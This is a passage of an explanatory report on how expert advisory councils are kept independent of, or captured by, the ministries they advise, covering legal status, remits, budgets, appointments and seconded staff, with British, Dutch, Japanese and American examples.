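# How expert advisory councils stay independent of ministries, and how seconded officials can capture them

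## What expert advisory councils are and how governments can control them

An expert advisory council is a standing or temporary body, made up wholly or partly of people from outside government, that advises a government but does not decide for it. *Internal Advisory Systems in Different Political-Administrative Regimes* (Schulz, Bressers and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of such councils in Germany at around 400, and the Netherlands kept 26 permanent ones after a 1997 reform closed many others. British councils advise on subjects including food, road safety and building design. During the coronavirus pandemic, many governments set up new task forces of virologists, epidemiologists and economists.

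A government that sets up a council usually wants knowledge and credibility. Its own officials may not know enough about vaccines or pension arithmetic, and a policy recommended by outside experts is easier to defend in parliament than one that looks like the governing party's own idea. But experts who are free to speak may recommend something the government does not want, or conclude that it has misunderstood the problem. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, call this a fundamental dilemma, because a government that steers its experts to avoid unwelcome advice risks losing the credibility it wanted from them.

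Governments can have ordinary reasons for not wanting the advice. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) mentions advice that would require unpopular measures before an election, and advice that the opposition has already taken up, so that accepting it would look like giving in.

### What counts as an advisory council

Most councils work mainly for one ministry, the sponsoring ministry, which sets them up, pays for them or receives their advice. Members typically have other jobs, often at universities, so the daily work is done by a secretariat, the staff who prepare papers, gather evidence and draft reports. The sponsoring ministry very often provides this staff too. The House of Commons' *Public bodies* (2018) describes the advice of British advisory bodies as "free from political control", just after noting that the sponsoring department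 funds them and often supplies the secretariat.

Some of these staff are on secondment, a temporary posting in which officials work for another body but keep their job, and usually their career, in the ministry they came from, called their home ministry. If the home ministry is also the sponsoring ministry, these officials are drafting advice to the people who will decide on their next promotion.

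Capture is a lasting bias in a council's advice towards the wishes of the ministry it is meant to advise independently. Writers on regulation mostly use the word for an industry's hold over its regulator, but this report uses it for the executive's hold over a council. One softened paragraph is not capture, and neither is agreeing with the ministry because the evidence supports its position. Capture is therefore hard to prove, because an observer would have to know what the same experts would have written if the ministry had not interfered.

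Laws differ on how many officials can sit on an advisory council before it no longer legally counts as one. Under the United States Code's chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), a committee falls outside the definition if all its members are federal employees. The Dutch framework act on advisory bodies, *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (Staatsblad, 1996), excludes any body in which more than half the members are ministry officials who sit there because of their work. A panel of nine officials and one professor would therefore meet the American definition but not the Dutch one.

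An expert advisory council differs from a regulator, which can grant licences, issue orders and impose fines. A council can only advise, and the American statute describes its function as "advisory only". Dutch drafting rules also separate the two, defining an independent administrative authority partly by excluding advisory bodies, as Kummeling reports in *Agencies in the Netherlands*. A government therefore risks less by losing control of a council than by losing control of a regulator, but a council has no powers to rely on if people stop believing it.

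The term "commission of inquiry" can mean a temporary advisory council or an investigation into a disaster. Sweden's commissions are temporary advisory councils that work through the policy options before the government settles on one. Norway's advisory commissions are similar, and dissolve after delivering a report. A disaster inquiry mainly seeks to establish what happened and who was responsible, often with legal powers to obtain evidence, and any policy advice is secondary.

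An in-house scientific unit consists of the ministry's own employees or those of an agency under it. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, is an executive agency, which the British government's guidance on *Public bodies reform* defines as a distinct unit that legally remains part of its department. Germany has about 43 research agencies and similar organisations. According to *Dynamics of change in internal policy advisory systems* (Veit, Hustedt and Bach, 2017), the agencies belong to the ministerial hierarchy, but how far a ministry may instruct them about research remains contested. Scientists in these units may be entirely candid, but unlike a visiting professor, they work for the government.

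The UK Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017) describes "Expert Committees" that operate inside a department but consist of independent experts. These committees are advisory councils in the sense used here because their members come from outside.

### A council with two masters

Political scientists often analyse delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out because the agent knows more or can do it better. If the agent also wants something different from the principal, this greater knowledge makes the agent hard to check. Hesstvedt and Christensen apply this to expert groups, treating the government as the principal and the group as a whole, not the individual expert, as the agent. The terms of reference, which set out the group's task, serve as the contract, and the government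 can often end the arrangement when it likes.

They add that the council has two principals, the elected politicians and the permanent officials of the ministry to which it is in practice attached.

Politicians worry about their programme and the next election, and a council that contradicts the minister gives the opposition something to quote. Officials think further ahead. A ministry tends to have a settled view of its field, which may have outlasted several ministers, and it competes with other ministries for money and influence. Its officials would like outside experts to strengthen that view and have reason to be wary of those who might overturn it. When the minister and officials disagree, the same council report may please the minister and alarm the ministry.

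Governments have two broad ways of controlling a council. Control by design means steering it before it starts work, through its remit, members, staff and budget. A council set up to find ways of cutting a subsidy will find it awkward to recommend increasing it. If the chair already shares the government's outlook, nobody needs to persuade the chair later. Control by intervention means steering the council while it works, by redrafting its text, pressing for a particular recommendation, or letting members know what the ministry would find acceptable.

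The choice of staff is a design decision made at the start, but it also determines who will be able to intervene for as long as the council sits.

Hesstvedt and Christensen expected politicians to rely on design and officials mostly on intervention. Interviews and records from Norwegian commissions mostly supported this, but officials used design more than expected.

Ministers want a council for its credibility, which open meddling would destroy, so they hold back where officials do not. Outside members are also hard to pressure quietly, because a professor does not depend on the minister for a salary and can go to the newspapers. The British government faced controversy when it sacked David Nutt, the head of the Home Office's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (Research Professional News, 2011) reports that the controversy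 prompted a consultation, which led to a revised code of practice for all such committees.

Officials have a good reason to attend council meetings, since somebody has to tell the experts whether the tax office could administer their proposal, or that the ministry tried something similar ten years ago and dropped it. If a minister says an idea will not work, council members take it as pressure, but they take the same statement from an official with twenty years in the field as information, and are often right to. An official can use the same words to help a council or to steer it, and may not always know which he or she is doing. Governments can therefore intervene more easily through officials than through ministers, and councils find it harder to object.

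The account also predicts that politicians will care most about councils in expensive and prominent fields, and that officials will exert most control where their ministry is strong, as finance ministries tend to be. A strong ministry has more invested in existing policy and more in-house expertise to use in arguments. Technical work is harder for ministers to control. A minister who cannot follow an epidemiological model will struggle to correct the people who built it, but might therefore take more care over whom to appoint. Officials trained in the same discipline do not have this difficulty.

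The two masters may not always conflict. On a new and uncertain problem, neither may have a fixed view, and both may want to learn. Hesstvedt and Christensen accept that uncertainty loosens control but doubt that it removes the motive for it, and they point to the fierce politics around expert inquiries into climate change and financial crises. Some control is also reasonable, such as insisting that advice arrive on time and answer the question the government asked. Whether control counts as capture depends on what happens to the content of the advice, and a deadline does not usually bias that content.

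### Four kinds of independence

It is more useful to treat a council's independence as four properties than as one, because different decisions create them and a government can grant one while withholding another.

Legal independence depends on whether the executive can abolish the council or rewrite its task on its own. Statutory councils, which are created by an act of the legislature, have more legal independence because the executive cannot lawfully abolish them on its own. Personal independence depends on who picks the members, how long they serve, and whether they can lose their seats for what they say. Staff independence depends on whom the secretariat answers to and who controls its members' careers. Financial independence depends on who sets the budget and who can cut it.

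The Dutch act, in its Staatsblad text of 1996, shows how unevenly a single law can distribute them.

| Independence | What the council gets | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | A standing council requires an act of parliament | A decree is enough for temporary councils |
| Personal | Officials may not be members where the council advises on subjects they work on; dismissal requires unfitness or other weighty grounds | It appoints the members, for terms of up to four years, and can reappoint them twice |
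| Staff | The secretary answers only to the council for council work | The minister appoints, promotes, suspends and dismisses the secretary, after consulting the chair |
| Financial | The council drafts its own budget, which has a separate entry in the ministry's budget | The council must manage with what the budget law provides |

The staff row is unusual because the secretary reports to the council on the work, but the minister appoints the secretary. The minister also sets the council's annual work programme and can change it, although the council may still give advice that nobody requested.

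A council with three of the four kinds of independence can still be captured if it lacks the fourth. Suppose parliament creates a Coastal Defence Council by statute and funds it directly. Its nine members are professors on single seven-year terms, and nobody can dismiss them for their opinions. But the council has no staff, so the water ministry, which has built sea walls for decades, lends it five officials for two years at a time. When the council asks for a paper comparing higher walls with moving villages inland, the officials use the ministry's cost model because it is the one they know. They conclude that walls are the better option and give relocation a page and a half near the back. The members, who meet eight days a year, correct a few figures and sign. If this happens in report after report, the ministry has captured the council through its staff, quite possibly without anyone giving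 an order.

There is some evidence that formal guarantees alone are not enough to secure independence. Yesilkagit and van Thiel (2008), in *Political Influence and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, studied more than 200 Dutch public sector organisations and found that formal autonomy did not reinforce autonomy in practice. Their sample was not specific to advisory councils, so the result applies to councils only loosely. The Cabinet Office similarly concluded that an administrative classification cannot guarantee the independence of British advisory bodies. It also wanted a leaner set of public bodies at the time, and the conclusion suited that aim.

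### Distance and closeness

How near should a council be to the ministry it advises? There are two starting positions, and both have sensible people behind them.

The argument for keeping advisory councils at a distance from ministries is that it protects honesty. Krick, Holst and Gornitzka (2017) state the expectation that the further an advisory institution is from the political administration, the less political control there will be over the expertise it produces. Experts who see the same officials every week may begin to leave out what those officials would find tiresome, and a council that only repeats what the ministry already thinks may give the government nothing more than an endorsement. Similarly, Jon Pierre and Jenny de Fine Licht, whose work on national audit offices was summarised by JEPP Online, warn that auditors in continuous dialogue with the bodies they audit may compromise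 their autonomy. Distance also affects which subjects councils consider. Gottstein and Matz complain that government-appointed bodies often have no authority to answer questions they haven't been asked, while politicians focused on an election may overlook long-term questions.

Those who favour keeping councils close to ministries reply that honest advice is of little use if it is late, impractical or unread. The ministry holds much of the data and knows when the decision will be made. Gottstein and Matz also support this view, observing that scientists often deliver advice at the wrong moment or to the wrong people because they do not know who actually prepares the decision. Veit and colleagues distinguish the credibility of advice (its scientific soundness) from its salience (its relevance and timeliness for policymakers). They associate salience with organisational proximity to politicians,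 and see an apparent trade-off between credibility and salience. After the pandemic had put British science advice under strain, the Royal Society's *Submission to the Government Office for Science's consultation* (2021) asked for a stronger role for secretariats and better understanding between scientists and policymakers, which suggests that the Society did not see contact as the main danger. Whether governments follow the advice of close councils more often is an empirical question.

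Familiarity with officials can give a council better information, but it can also change what members are willing to write. Much of the disagreement over whether to keep officials away is about which effect matters more. The two sides also sometimes have different kinds of contact in mind. A chair who has lunch with the minister and a secretary who expects to return to the minister's department are both "close", but they put different kinds of independence at risk.

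Governments tend to want advisory bodies to be both independent and under political control. Schulz and colleagues found that governments in five European countries tried to regulate their advisory bodies while stressing the bodies' independence. *Advisory system*, the Dutch government's summary of its own arrangements, describes the bodies as independent and lists better political direction of them among the aims of the act governing them.

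Britain's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) is the most explicit about the tension between a council's independence and its ties to the sponsoring department. Under the code, councils should expect to work free of influence from ministers and departmental officials. Yet the secretariat commonly comes from the sponsoring department, which the code defends as a "two-way channel of communication". Secretaries should tell colleagues in the department about the nature of the council's discussions and warn the council of issues that concern the department, but they must not let normal departmental interests constrain them. These duties will sometimes conflict, and most secretaries have a reason to favour the department because they will work there next.

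## Founding a council: legal status, remit and budget

The founding text is a government's best chance to build in control over a council, because the council has no members yet who could object. The text may be an act of parliament, a decree or a few lines on a ministry's website. It should settle who receives the advice, who picks the questions, who decides the budget and how the council can end. If it leaves one of these open, the sponsoring ministry will usually decide it later.

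### Act of parliament or ministerial decision

A minister who creates a council by simple decision can have it running within weeks, fit it to the problem at hand and close it when the problem has gone. Creating one by act of parliament takes much longer, and an outdated remit may survive for years because nobody finds parliamentary time to amend it.

In 2017 the Cabinet Office favoured flexibility and made the expert committee the default for new British advisory bodies. Such a committee sits inside a department and usually has no statute behind it. Chairs and departments had told the Cabinet Office's reviewers that losing arm's-length status would not stop a body from acting independently. But this evidence mostly concerned bodies that still existed, and legal protection matters most when a minister wants to close one. The Cabinet Office still allowed arm's-length status for a body that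 scrutinises its department's own decisions, where others, such as Parliament, rely on that scrutiny.

Calling a council "statutory" does not always mean that the law requires it to exist. In 2016, around half of Britain's 141 arm's-length advisory bodies had some basis in statute. Some of the others rested on general laws that let ministers create advisory committees as they see fit. Because such laws do not require a council, a minister can close one as easily as open it.

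The British government launched the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise on the governance of data and AI. A former senior official quoted in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* recalled an early assumption that the centre would leave government or gain a statutory footing, but it did neither. The centre went through four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and in 2023 the government brought it entirely inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

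That August the department told the eight outside experts on the centre's advisory board that it would disband the board. The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The government made no public announcement and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who was interim chair, told The Record that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

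The department said that the members had fixed terms and that it now wanted to draw on a broader group of experts. A former member told Computer Weekly that the board could have carried on. Lawrence said he had "strong suspicions", but neither article identifies any advice that ministers might have wanted to punish, and loss of interest would explain the closure just as well. If the board had been statutory, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to abolish it and defend their reasons there. The rest of the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, and in 2025 the government merged it into the department and the Government Digital Service, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*.

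The AI Council, a non-statutory committee the government set up in 2019, ended more openly. The government's page *AI Council* gives 21 June 2023 as the date of its final meeting and adds that members will be invited to advise the department individually. Within one summer, the department had replaced two panels that met and kept minutes with a list of people it could consult.

By mid-2026, five central departments had a "college of experts", a list of specialists they can consult. The Institute for Government favours the model for its flexibility and the wider range of academics it brings in. The model is weaker on independence because the department decides which expert to ask about which question, the experts don't have to agree on a common text, and the department need not consult an expert again if it disliked the last answer. The Institute warns that constant reorganisation makes it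 harder to recruit members and reduces the use of advice. It suggests strengthening standing bodies that work well, if necessary by statute. This can happen quickly. The Trade and Agriculture Commission began without a statute in 2020, and the Trade Act 2021 replaced it with a statutory commission.

Under the Dutch framework act on advisory bodies, a council needs its own act of parliament unless it fits one of two exceptions. The act's original text in Staatsblad gives the three resulting types of council quite different rights.

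| | Standing council | Temporary council | One-off council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Act of parliament | Royal decree | Royal decree or ministerial order |
| Duration | No fixed end | Up to four years, plus one extension of up to two | Until it has delivered its advice |
| Parliament's part | Votes on it | Gets four weeks' notice | Hears about it after the decision |
| Advice on its own initiative | Yes | Yes | No |
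| Direct requests from parliament | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafts its own budget | Yes | Yes | No |

A minister who finds a standing council inconvenient can use a one-off council instead. De Vries (2001), in *De staat van advies*, the interior minister's first report on how the act was working, counted 38 one-off councils between 1997 and 2000, against 23 standing and 9 temporary ones. The number of new one-off councils rose every year.

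Ministries set up one-off councils mostly for practical reasons. A standing council's work programme for the following year had to be ready in September and usually left too little room for questions that came up later. A one-off council could start at once, and its report often got press attention. Some standing councils nevertheless felt undermined by ministries, especially when they thought they could have answered the question better. The fourth evaluation of the act, available from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service, again advises ministries to use one-off and temporary councils sparingly.

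A founding act might require the ministry to offer a question to the standing council before setting up another body to answer it. Drafters should also put the important guarantees in the act itself, because ministers usually write the implementing rules. South Korea's government, for example, used a decree to weaken the statute that established a ferry inquiry.

### Who receives the advice

When a council advises a single minister, a specific person is responsible for reading the report, and the council can find out when the decision is due. But one ministry can then shelve the report on its own. According to De Vries, tying each Dutch council to a particular minister also encouraged narrow departmental thinking, although many of the problems the councils worked on crossed ministerial boundaries.

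The Climate Change Committee, Britain's statutory adviser on emissions targets, advises the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland under the *Climate Change Act 2008*. When it advises the UK minister on a carbon budget, the legal cap on emissions over a period of years, it must send the devolved governments a copy at the same time. It also puts a yearly progress report before Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Different parties often run these governments, so when a minister in London wants a finding to go unnoticed, other recipients may want to publicise it.

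Giving the legislature a right to ask for advice is a more direct way to reduce a ministry's control over a council. Either chamber of the Dutch parliament can ask a council for advice in writing. When the framework act was drafted, members of parliament wanted this right so that they could argue with the government without depending on it for expertise. But between 1997 and 2000 the upper house made no requests and the lower house hardly any. De Vries cites one council's finding that members hardly knew the right existed. The lower house's rules of procedure also sent requests through the minister concerned, which undermined the aim of making members less dependent on the government.

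A parliament's right to request reports from the council needs a working procedure as well as a legal clause. For example, a parliament could let a committee write to the council directly and assign one of its clerks to track requests. But if opposition parties can order reports whenever they want to embarrass a minister, the ministry may start treating the council as an opponent. Requiring a vote of the whole chamber or of a committee, rather than accepting requests from single members, would reduce that risk.

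### Who sets the questions

A remit alone can steer a council, as the AI Council's did. The government's *AI Council* page lists public understanding of AI and "tackling negative perceptions, to boost confidence of this technology" as one of the council's three main areas of focus. A council with that task would have found it awkward to report that some of the public's suspicions were justified.

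The Dutch council on regulatory burden, the Adviescollege toetsing regeldruk, also has a remit that favours one policy direction. Rijksoverheid's *Adviescollege toetsing regeldruk krijgt stevigere rol* (2025), a Dutch government announcement, gives the council's purpose as fewer unnecessary burdens and more workable rules. The council gained a permanent statutory basis on 1 January 2026. Its members may judge bills independently, but the cabinet that made it permanent was already cutting rules, and the council's job is to help with that.

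Still, somebody has to set priorities, and ministries know which decisions are coming. A reasonable compromise is to let the ministry ask questions, but to let others ask them too. The law can also require a council to advise on some questions. For example, the Climate Change Committee must advise on the level of each carbon budget at least six months before the deadline for setting it, whether or not the minister wants the advice.

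About 160 Dutch laws required the government to seek advice until a 1995 act removed the obligation, because compulsory consultation was slowing down legislation. Van der Burg (2026), the state secretary responsible for the advisory system, confirmed to parliament that the cabinet still does not want new consultation duties. Dutch ministers can therefore bypass most councils by not asking for their advice.

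The remedy is to let the council advise without being asked. Under Article 18 of the Dutch framework act, as printed in Staatsblad, a council may advise the minister on its own initiative ("uit eigen beweging"), but it must promptly tell the minister and both chambers of parliament that it intends to do so. The notice gives the ministry time to prepare a rebuttal, but it also makes it hard for anyone to quietly talk the council out of the project, because parliament already knows about it.

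In the act's first four years, councils rarely used their power to give unrequested advice. They believed they should work mainly on what the government and parliament wanted to know, and feared that nobody would take unrequested advice seriously. De Vries reports that they still wanted to keep the power, which they considered important to their independence. It is hard to say how much it was worth to them. A ministry may word its questions more fairly if it knows that the council can answer a different one, and a count of reports would not show this effect.

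The Climate Change Committee has no clause in quite those terms. Under section 39 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* it may carry out research in exercising its functions and publish the results, and its annual report must contain its own views. Ministers may give it guidance, which it must take into account, and directions, which it must obey, but they have no power "to direct the Committee as to the content of any advice or report". That limit is worth copying into any founding law because it lets a government set deadlines and procedures without dictating the conclusions.

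Ministers could still keep a council too busy to choose its own subjects. The Climate Change Committee must provide advice, analysis or other assistance on climate change whenever one of the governments asks for it. Ministries regularly overloaded Dutch secretariats with questions that were not in the work programme. A founding text could guard against this by reserving part of the council's time, say a fifth, for subjects it chooses itself. The Dutch act requires the work programme to allow for unrequested advice but does not specify how much.

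### Who controls the money

Neither the Climate Change Committee nor the Dutch councils have much legal protection for their budgets. Under section 40 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, each government may give the Committee whatever sum it chooses, "subject to such conditions as the authority thinks fit". So although ministers may not alter the Committee's advice, they can decide how many analysts it will have for the next report.

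A Dutch council drafts its own budget but needs the minister's authorisation to hire outside experts, and de Vries describes it as financially subordinate to the minister who manages the money. In their own evaluations, councils complained mainly about shortages in their research budgets. A council that cannot pay for its own research will probably rely on the ministry's figures, so even a fairly small cut can do disproportionate harm to its independence.

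The 1996 act required separate budget entries for standing and temporary councils, which would let members of parliament see a cut and ask about it. Thirty years later, Van der Burg told members that ministries do not show planned spending separately for most advisory councils and committees, and promised a one-off overview. The members who had asked about costs also asked whether publicly funded councils should propose measures such as a meat tax. Van der Burg replied that councils are free to propose them and the cabinet to reject them.

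British advisory councils often have very small budgets. The Cabinet Office put government funding for all 141 arm's-length advisory bodies at under £16 million a year, and most received less than £100,000. A small council's larger cost may be its secretariat, typically two officials from the host department with combined salaries of about £70,000. These officials often have other duties, and the councils do not produce their own accounts. A department can therefore halve a council's secretariat by reassigning one official, without changing any published figure.

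Governments have good reasons to keep control of budgets. They sometimes need to save money everywhere, and a guaranteed income could keep a useless council alive. But outsiders cannot tell whether a cut is part of a general saving or a punishment. A founding law could require the ministry to publish, together, the council's budget request, the amount it received and the average cut elsewhere in the ministry. This would cost almost nothing and leave the decision with the government. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would give stronger protection, particularly if the period did not end just after an election.

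### How a council can end

Departmental decisions ended the CDEI's board and the AI Council. An expiry date is fairer in one respect, because everyone knows it in advance and the government does not have to single out a council for closure. But if the date falls soon after a sensitive report, members who want the council to continue have a reason to be tactful. Expiry dates also don't always remove councils that have outlived their use. De Vries found that temporary Dutch councils tended to become permanent.

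The British government would need a new act to abolish the Climate Change Committee, as would the Dutch government to abolish one of its standing councils. The part of the *Climate Change Act 2008* that creates the Committee gives ministers no power to wind it up, and the Dutch framework act gives ministers no such power over councils that parliament has created. Someone drafting a founding law should check that no other article lets ministers dissolve the council or transfer its functions by order.

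The Dutch framework act requires each standing council to evaluate its own work at least every four years, and the minister must tell parliament what he or she thinks of the result. The early evaluations hardly discussed whether the council should continue to exist, perhaps because the councils wrote them themselves.

A government that needs an act to abolish advisory councils has to move more slowly and argue its case in public, but it can still get its way if it has a majority. The Netherlands had 119 external advisory councils in 1995, and a series of acts abolished most of them. De Vries counted 23 standing councils afterwards, while Schulz and colleagues give 26. The reform was partly meant to replace officials and interest groups with independent experts. In many of the old councils, these members had bargained with each other and then presented ministers with a finished compromise.

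In October 2026, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid* (2026) announced another round of cuts, which would substantially reduce the number of standing councils, currently 28, and advisory committees, currently about 150. The cabinet wants to set targets before the end of the year. It argues that the growing number of bodies that check, supervise and advise creates unnecessary work, and it also has to save €900 million on central government in 2027. Standing councils are protected by a parliamentary vote, but committees outside the framework act are not. Until the cabinet says which bodies it wants to close, however, all of them have some reason to avoid annoying it.

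### Japan's deliberation councils

Japan has had a legal framework for government advisory councils since 1948. These councils, called *shingikai* (deliberation councils), are attached to ministries and agencies. The chapter *Councils, policy analysis and policy evaluation* (2022) lists their official purposes, which include supplying expertise that the government lacks, reflecting public opinion and ensuring fairness. Critics have long said that many councils served other purposes. The chapter cites the political scientist Sato, who wrote in 1985 that council discussions usually followed a script prepared by the administration.

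The government eventually acknowledged the complaint. According to The Japan Times, its April 2000 plan for reorganising the councils began by referring to "criticism that they were being used as cover" for bureaucratic control. Neither source measures how many councils worked this way, but the government probably would not have opened its own plan with this criticism if it applied to only a few.

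The 1948 act did not prevent this, because it left the main means of control with the ministries. It provided for councils in general, and ministries and agencies set up the formal ones under it. Ministers and officials then chose the members and tried to control the discussion. A ministry in that position has no reason to abolish a council, so protection against abolition would have made little difference. A legal basis may even have helped the ministries, since a recommendation from an official council looks more impressive than one from a group the ministry invited informally.

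The Japan Times reports that in the reform the government abolished 121 councils and replaced them with 78, of which 29 were for basic policy and 49 were concerned mainly with enforcing laws. That is a net reduction of 43, so much of the reform consisted of mergers. The chapter on policy analysis counts 118 formal councils in July 2012. The number may have risen again, but the 78 may leave out councils that the plan did not touch, and the two counts may use different definitions.

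Cutting the number of councils does not by itself change who chooses the members or prepares the discussion. Japanese ministries can also convene informal councils, which *Councils, policy analysis and policy evaluation* describes as impossible to count. A ministry that lost a formal council in the reform could have invited many of the same people to an informal one.

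## Appointing and removing members

A founding law can guarantee a council's existence and let it choose its own subjects, but a minister who picks every member may be able to influence the council without interfering with either. Appointment involves several small decisions, each of which can bias a council even if no one tells members what to think.

### Nomination and selection

Ministers rarely know many coastal ecologists or pension actuaries, so officials usually draw up the list of candidates. They tend to think first of academics who have worked with the ministry before and were easy to deal with. Norwegian ministries, for example, have repeatedly appointed some favoured academics. The list may therefore contain no critics, even if nobody deliberately excluded them.

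An open call, which the European Commission used for its scientific panel on general-purpose AI, lets people the officials have never met apply, but officials still sort the applications. A founding law can go further and reserve some seats for nominees of universities or national academies. Academies are biased too, usually towards older people and established disciplines, but their biases differ from the ministry's.

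If one minister makes the final choice, all the members owe their seats to the same person. The law can divide that power. The four governments that the Climate Change Committee advises appoint its members jointly, so none of them can fill it with allies. Giving each government or party its own seats is easier to agree on, but each may send a loyalist, and the members may then bargain instead of weighing evidence. Joint appointment favours candidates nobody objects to, which is a milder drawback.

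### Criteria and the American balance rule

Suppose the founding text of the imaginary Coastal Defence Council required every member to have ten years' experience in coastal engineering. Most coastal engineers have spent their careers building walls, and few have helped to move a village, so the requirement would bias the council towards walls before it had met. Reserving one seat for an ecologist and another for a planner would do more for the council's independence than stricter requirements for engineers.

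By 1970 a US House committee estimated that more than 1,800 advisory bodies were serving the federal government, and some members of Congress worried that they had become a "fifth branch" of government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. This was meant to stop an agency from assembling a panel that already agreed with it and presenting the result as outside advice.

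Congress wrote more exact rules for some committees. Committees on workplace safety must represent employers and workers equally, and half of the ten members advising on a conservation area in Colorado must live in or near three named counties. It is much easier to check where a member lives than whether points of view are balanced, because the act does not list the views that count.

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, examined how well committees meet the general standard. They drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on American advisory committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017, under parts of four administrations. They then looked for each person in a database that scores political donors on a left–right scale based on whom they gave money to. Most scores lie between −2 (liberal) and +2 (conservative). Only 1,081 of the sampled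 members had made enough donations to have a score.

Committee members leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Feinstein and Hemel compared each new member's score with a separate score for the president, based on the president's positions on votes in Congress. A one-point difference between presidents, roughly the gap between Barack Obama and George W. Bush, was associated with a 0.611-point difference in a new member's expected score. That is close to the 0.626 points between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. Members' views did not follow those of the current Congress or of the Congress that had created the committee.

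On this evidence, the balance rule did not prevent presidents from choosing the advisers they wanted. Jay Bybee, a law professor who later became a federal judge, had feared that it would.

Donations are a fair guide to a donor's politics. The scores change little over time and predict how donors answer survey questions about abortion or immigration. But 57% of the sampled members had no score. Feinstein and Hemel suspect that many politically motivated people do not donate. If instead the members without scores did not shift at all, the average shift across all members would be only about 0.26 points.

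The sample also contained about one person for every committee that existed in those years, so it can show that the system as a whole shifted with the president, but not that any particular committee was unbalanced, which is what the law forbids. A separate check on nine committees dealing with the environment, finance and tax gave consistent results. The data don't show why the shift happened. Administrations may have picked sympathisers, or experts may have refused to serve a president they disliked. The study also used donations to measure members' general political beliefs and did not measure the advice they gave. A toxicologist who gives money to Democrats may interpret a study of lead poisoning the same way as a Republican colleague.

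Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies created and convened more policy committees when the president's politics differed from those of the agency's career officials. Democratic administrations relied on committees more at the Pentagon, where career staff are relatively conservative, and Republican administrations relied on them more at the Environmental Protection Agency, where career staff are relatively liberal. In four case studies, political appointees used a committee to get round career staff. They succeeded in two cases, career staff defeated a committee on the detention of immigrant families in the third, and the fourth was unfinished. So a council can oppose a ministry's officials because it sides with the minister, and rules that only keep officials off the council would not prevent this.

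### Conflicts of interest and serving officials

Rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money from industry. A professor whose laboratory depends on research contracts from the sponsoring ministry has at least as much reason to soften criticism of it as an industry-funded member has to soften criticism of a company, so declaration forms should cover those contracts too.

A strict conflict-of-interest rule can bias a council. In a small field, banning anyone who has taken industry money may exclude most of the people who understand the technology, and banning anyone with a government grant may leave mainly people paid by industry. If the minister decides case by case which conflicts matter, he or she can use the rule to exclude critics. It is safer to require the same published declaration of interests from every candidate and to let someone outside the ministry decide who must sit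 out which discussion.

Serving officials have a different kind of conflict, since they cannot easily vote against their own minister. Other members will also take whatever they say as the ministry's position. The Dutch ban on appointing officials who work on a council's subjects avoids both problems. A council that needs their knowledge can invite them as observers, who answer questions and leave before the members agree on conclusions.

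### Terms, staggering and renewal

The choices described so far have most of their effect at appointment, and a member whom the ministry picked as a sympathiser may change sides after reading the evidence. Short renewable terms and removal at will matter more because they put pressure on all members, including those chosen fairly, throughout their service.

If a member has a two-year renewable term and their first large report takes eighteen months, the draft will be ready just as officials begin to think about reappointments. That timing can put pressure on the member without anyone mentioning it. The minister can decline to renew the appointment without having to explain a dismissal, because the term has simply ended. The British government defended closing its data ethics board in much the same way.

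American committees are exposed to this because, unless a statute provides otherwise, the government must renew or re-establish each one every two years. Feinstein and Hemel note that this requirement effectively sets members' terms at two years as well.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly members feel pressure to soften advice to keep their seats, because those who do so don't disclose it. A member with a secure job elsewhere would lose little by giving up an unpaid seat. But a seat on a national council brings prestige and access, which matter particularly to someone in mid-career, and a ministry does not need every member to be cautious to influence the council's advice.

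Renewal also has legitimate uses, since it lets a government keep a good member and drop one who doesn't prepare for meetings. A Dutch council member can serve for up to twelve years, but only if the government reappoints them twice. A single term of seven to nine years gives a council nearly as much experience without the need for reappointment, but a bad appointment lasts longer.

Staggering spreads the ends of terms over several years so that no government can replace every member at once. If terms last *T* years, vacancies come at regular intervals and nobody leaves early, a government in office for *g* years fills a share *g*/*T* of the seats. A four-year government therefore fills two thirds of the seats if terms last six years, and less than half only if they last more than eight, twice its time in office. On a council of nine with single nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant each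 year, and a four-year government fills four. Resignations will raise that number, and a party that wins two elections in a row will still fill a majority of the seats.

In a fast-moving subject, some members' knowledge will become outdated over nine years. A council can invite younger specialists to join its working groups to fill the gaps, which is easier than protecting the independence of members whose terms are too short.

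If all members' terms end on the same date, a new government may get to replace the whole council in its first month, or an outgoing one may fill every seat just before it leaves.

### The chair and the President's Council of Advisors

The chair usually decides what goes on the agenda, who drafts the difficult chapters and when discussion ends. A minister who appoints only the chair may therefore gain more influence than one who appoints three ordinary members. Letting members elect the chair from among themselves removes most of this influence, but ministers may be less responsive to a chair they did not choose.

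The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), by contrast, has little formal independence from the president. Donald Trump's founding order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), makes two presidential advisers members and co-chairs: the one for science and technology and the one for AI and cryptocurrency. The council must respond to requests from the president or the co-chairs, and departments must supply information when the co-chairs ask for it. The president appoints the other members, and the council can have at most 24 in total. The order gives these appointees no fixed terms and no protection against removal, and the council ends after two years unless the president extends it.

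The criteria are loose. Outside members must be "distinguished individuals and representatives" from beyond the federal government, with diverse perspectives and expertise. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised leading scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government.

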